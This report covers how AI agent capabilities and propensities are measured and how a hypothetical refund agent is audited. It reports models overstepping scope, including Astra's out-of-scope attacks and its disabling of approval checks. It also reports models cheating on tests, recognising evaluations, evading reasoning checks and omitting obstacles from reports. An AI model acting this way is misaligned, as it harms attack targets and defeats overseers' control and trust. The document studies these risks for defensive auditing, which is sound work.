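METR updated its time horizon measure on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that models were still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. This weakness matters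 for disputed refunds, where a program often can't check whether the decision was right.

AI agents appear to handle much shorter tasks in everyday work inside AI companies than benchmarks suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. These multiples are rough because Naam inferred the benchmark figures from a general index of capability and adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

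Success rates also vary widely with the type of work. *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own research, agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run the company's models. A deployer therefore can't treat a model's headline result as the success rate to expect on its own work.

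### How often a model oversteps

In a capability test, testers try to get the model to succeed, while in a propensity test they give it a choice and record what it does. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave each model a safe tool and a harmful tool that could complete the same task, and explicitly warned it not to use the harmful one. The safe tool kept returning errors, and the researchers added pressures such as deadlines and shortages of money.

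The results depended heavily on details that a deployer controls, such as tool names. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% for choosing the harmful tool when the tool's name made the harm obvious and 59.3% when the name sounded harmless, though the tool's function and the warnings about it were identical. Newer models may respond differently to tool names, but a deployer would have to test this with its own product's names.

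A model's answers about risk are an even weaker guide to its actions. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, asked models whether actions described in general terms were risky, and the models recognised more than 98% of the risks. As agents in the corresponding situations, the same models acted safely less than 26% of the time. The situations came from runs in which agents had already done something risky, so the low figure doesn't describe ordinary use.

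The results also show how much the rest of the product matters. GPT-4o acted safely in 9.1% of cases with a plain prompt, 53.6% with added safety instructions, and 72.3% with a reviewer built from the same model. A GPT-4o score reported without specifying the prompt and the reviewer would therefore be of little use to a deployer.

Two tests from September 2026 rank OpenAI's Astra and Sol in opposite orders. Astra did far better than Sol in OpenAI's own test of scope, described earlier. AISI ran a simulation that gave a model a security task with a defined scope but also let it attack software projects outside that scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such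 activity.

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI counts a model as cheating if it takes an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by Socket, which sells software security, describes an OpenAI simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which OpenAI recorded 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra.

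| Test | What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult or impossible tasks, from OpenAI | Cases in which the model went beyond its target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI's simulation, from Help Net Security | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests, from Axios | Tests in which the model attempted to cheat | 12.6% | No figure |
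| Internal coding tasks, from Socket | Serious flags per 1,000 tasks | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Sol's figures range from about one in 750 to nearly one in two. All can be accurate because each applies to its own tasks, instructions and definition of overstepping. A deployer who saw only OpenAI's two tests would conclude that Astra was safer, while one who saw only AISI's simulation would conclude the opposite. The two tests also covered different forms of overreach. AISI concluded that past incidents are valuable for designing tests, but that finding failures no earlier model has shown remains an unsolved technical problem.

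The simulated conditions also affected the 29.2% figure. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of those runs might have ended differently in a product where a person read the request and refused it. But even when AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed such an attack.

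Unclear instructions may have contributed to AISI's July incident too, in which agents acted on the live internet. OpenAI says the prompt listed the systems in scope but didn't tell the agents how they could use their internet access. AISI describes the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new". This wording is sensible because it doesn't present an observation from one set-up as a general rate.

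Propensity scores are more useful when testers report them separately for each kind of situation. Let $w_s$ be the share of a product's sessions that involve situation $s$, and $\pi_s$ the rate at which the model oversteps in that situation. The product's overall rate is then

$$\pi = \sum_s w_s\,\pi_s.$$

In a hypothetical example, a model approves an improper refund in 0.1% of calm conversations and 20% of those where the customer threatens legal action. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would give a rate of about 10%. If only 1% of the deployer's customers make such threats, the rate in its product would be about 0.3%, or six improper approvals in 2,000 conversations a day. The deployer can calculate this only if the testers publish both rates. Attackers will choose the situation that works, so a deployer who faces them should plan for the worst rate instead of the average.

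### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. AISI names this as the main limitation of its Astra simulation. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card, the safety report published with the model, that evaluation awareness limits what the test results show about behaviour outside tests. The problem appears to be growing. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the newer models' system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

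If a model recognises that it is being tested, this can bias its score in either direction. The model might behave well because it suspects that testers are watching, or attack freely because it believes the targets are not real. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation, but the real rate could be higher or lower than 29.2%.

Let $a$ be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. The measured rate is

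$$\hat\pi = a\,\pi_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,\pi_{\text{unaware}},$$

and the deployer wants to know $\pi_{\text{unaware}}$. Suppose that a model produces 300 clean runs, but recognised the test in 200 of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 100 runs provide evidence about its behaviour in use. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is then about 3%, not the 1% that 300 informative runs would support.

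Testers rarely know $a$. They can read the model's reasoning for signs of recognition, but Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6 Astra already recognised some tests without showing it. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded checks on its reasoning better than its predecessor in some tests. Reviews like METR's of GPT-5 may therefore be less reliable on newer models.

This problem does not affect a direct test of an enforced limit. An auditor can use the agent's credential in a short script to request a refund over the limit. The payment service either refuses or pays, and there is no model involved to recognise the test. The auditor still has to test the model to find out whether it would look for another way to issue the refund.

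### Auditing the refund product

The refund product from the earlier example has a $100 cap on each refund and a $5,000 daily cap, and its model makes 2,000 proposals a day. Suppose the vendor shows an auditor that the model has a long time horizon and made no wrong proposals in 300 test cases. Neither result describes the product's tools, credentials, caps or approvals.

The auditor therefore begins with a configuration record taken from the live system. It should list:

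- the model version and its instructions
- every tool, and every credential the agent can reach, with what each one allows at the payment service
- both caps, and which software applies them
- the refunds that need a manager's approval
- the people and programs that can change any of these settings

Such a record can be wrong. The specialists who built Zero Energy intended one level of access and set up another. Crane would have recorded the PocketOS token as one for managing domains. The auditor therefore has to attempt the forbidden actions, using test accounts and the agent's own credential:

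- a refund of $101
- a series of refunds that adds up to more than $5,000
- two refunds sent at the same moment, when only one fits under the daily cap
- a refund to an account other than the one that paid
- a change to the caps or the approval rules

The last attempt matters because models sometimes change such settings themselves. In one flagged case that Socket describes, Astra turned on every available action and turned off approval for each one before scheduling an automated task.

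If software enforces a fixed $100 refund limit, one refusal of a $101 refund is nearly conclusive evidence that the limit holds for that route, and repeating the request 1,000 times would add very little. The remaining uncertainty is about routes the auditor hasn't thought of, such as a separate tool for store credit. If a trained classifier makes the decision, its answers can vary, so the auditor needs many varied attempts and can only estimate how often the classifier fails.

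If the vendor's 300 clean trials were independent, the formula used earlier for events that never occur in a sample gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/300, or 1%, on the rate of wrong proposals. At 2,000 proposals a day, that allows up to about 20 wrong ones a day. A model that was wrong once in 1,000 proposals, or twice a day, would pass all 300 trials about 74% of the time. The auditor would need about 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one in 1,000.

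The bound also holds only if the trials resemble the product's real requests. If the vendor ran 30 cases ten times each, and the model always handles a given case the same way, the 300 runs count as only 30 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 9.5%, or 190 wrong proposals a day. If the trials contained no planted instructions, they provide no evidence about how the agent would respond to one.

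The enforced daily cap doesn't depend on any of these figures. Even if every proposal were wrong, the product couldn't pay out more than $5,000 in a day, as long as the cap covers every way it can pay out money.

The auditor should also report that the cap can delay valid refunds. Suppose the agent proposes 20 wrong refunds of $100 each in a day and 1,980 proper ones averaging $2, for a total of $5,960. If the requests arrive evenly, the system reaches the cap after about 84% of them. By then it has paid about 17 of the wrong refunds, and about 320 customers with valid claims have to wait. The cap limits the loss but doesn't separate good refunds from bad ones, so the deployer still benefits from a more accurate model.

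The auditor then checks the logs for evidence of actual use. A day that ends at the $5,000 cap instead of the usual $4,000 is a sign of trouble, even if nobody has noticed a wrong refund. The logs should be the payment service's own, because the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes. The auditor could check a random sample of 3,000 refunds, about a day and a half of traffic, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each. But logs from a month without an attack don't show what would happen during an attack.

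Different claims about the product need different evidence:

| Claim | Configuration record | Attempted forbidden action | Model-level score | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund can exceed $100 | Needed, to find the rule | Needed, to see it work | Not relevant | Can show a breach, not rule one out |
| The agent can't pay out more than $5,000 a day | Needed, for every credential within reach | Needed, on every known route | A capability score helps to show which other routes the model might find | Can show a breach, not rule one out |
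| Fewer than 1% of proposals are wrong | Needed, to match the test to the product | Not relevant | Needed, from cases like the product's own | Needed after launch |
| The agent can't get out of its server | Needed | Needed, with a model at least as strong as the one in use | Needed, for capability | Weak evidence |
| A manager approved every exception last month | Needed, to identify the exceptions | Helpful | Not relevant | Needed |

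Deployers have few shared standards for these tests. Anthropic says there is no rigorous, standardised way to compare how well agent systems resist prompt injection. Companies use their own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results. Anthropic proposes that standards bodies maintain shared benchmarks. These would help with the model-level column of the table, but every deployer would still have to supply its own configuration record.

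### What to test again after a change

IMDA advises organisations to manage changes carefully, because a small change can have an outsized effect, especially in a complex system. A full audit after every change would be expensive, and some results do survive. Which ones survive depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to test again | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New model, same permissions | Rate of wrong proposals, limits that exist only as instructions, resistance to planted instructions, unintended routes | Caps that the payment service enforces, on the routes already tested |
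| Cap on each refund rises from $100 to $500 | The new cap, and proposals between $100 and $500 | The daily cap |
| Daily cap rises from $5,000 to $20,000 | The new cap | The rate of wrong proposals, if the model receives no new information |
| New tool, such as store credit | The configuration record, forbidden actions through the new tool, and proposals that could use it | The model's scores in standard tests |
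| New instructions or harness | Rate of wrong proposals, limits that exist only as instructions, and any limits the harness enforces | Caps that the payment service enforces |

After the Zero Energy results, a deployer whose sandbox held against Sol has very little evidence that it would hold against Astra. The $100 cap doesn't depend on the model, but it is still worth testing once more with an attempt at $101, because the test takes almost no effort and developers often change other software when they change the model.

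A higher permission can increase the possible harm even if the model behaves as before. Raising the daily cap to $20,000 quadruples the maximum daily loss, which the deployer can calculate without running the model. Raising the cap on each refund requires new trials, because the earlier ones contained no proper refunds between $100 and $500. In both cases, the deployer should check whether the harness tells the model about the new limit. Kimi K3's reasoning about its approval setting suggests that this information can make a model bolder.

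IMDA also recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them after launch. The refund deployer could send 5% of requests, about 100 a day, to a new model with a separate daily cap of $250. If staff checked all of these refunds, they would have 300 results within three days, from real customers instead of a vendor's test. If they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would again be about 1%, and the deployer could keep raising the new model's share and cap as the sample grew. If the deployer buys the agent from a vendor that controls when the model changes, it can do this only if its contract requires advance notice.
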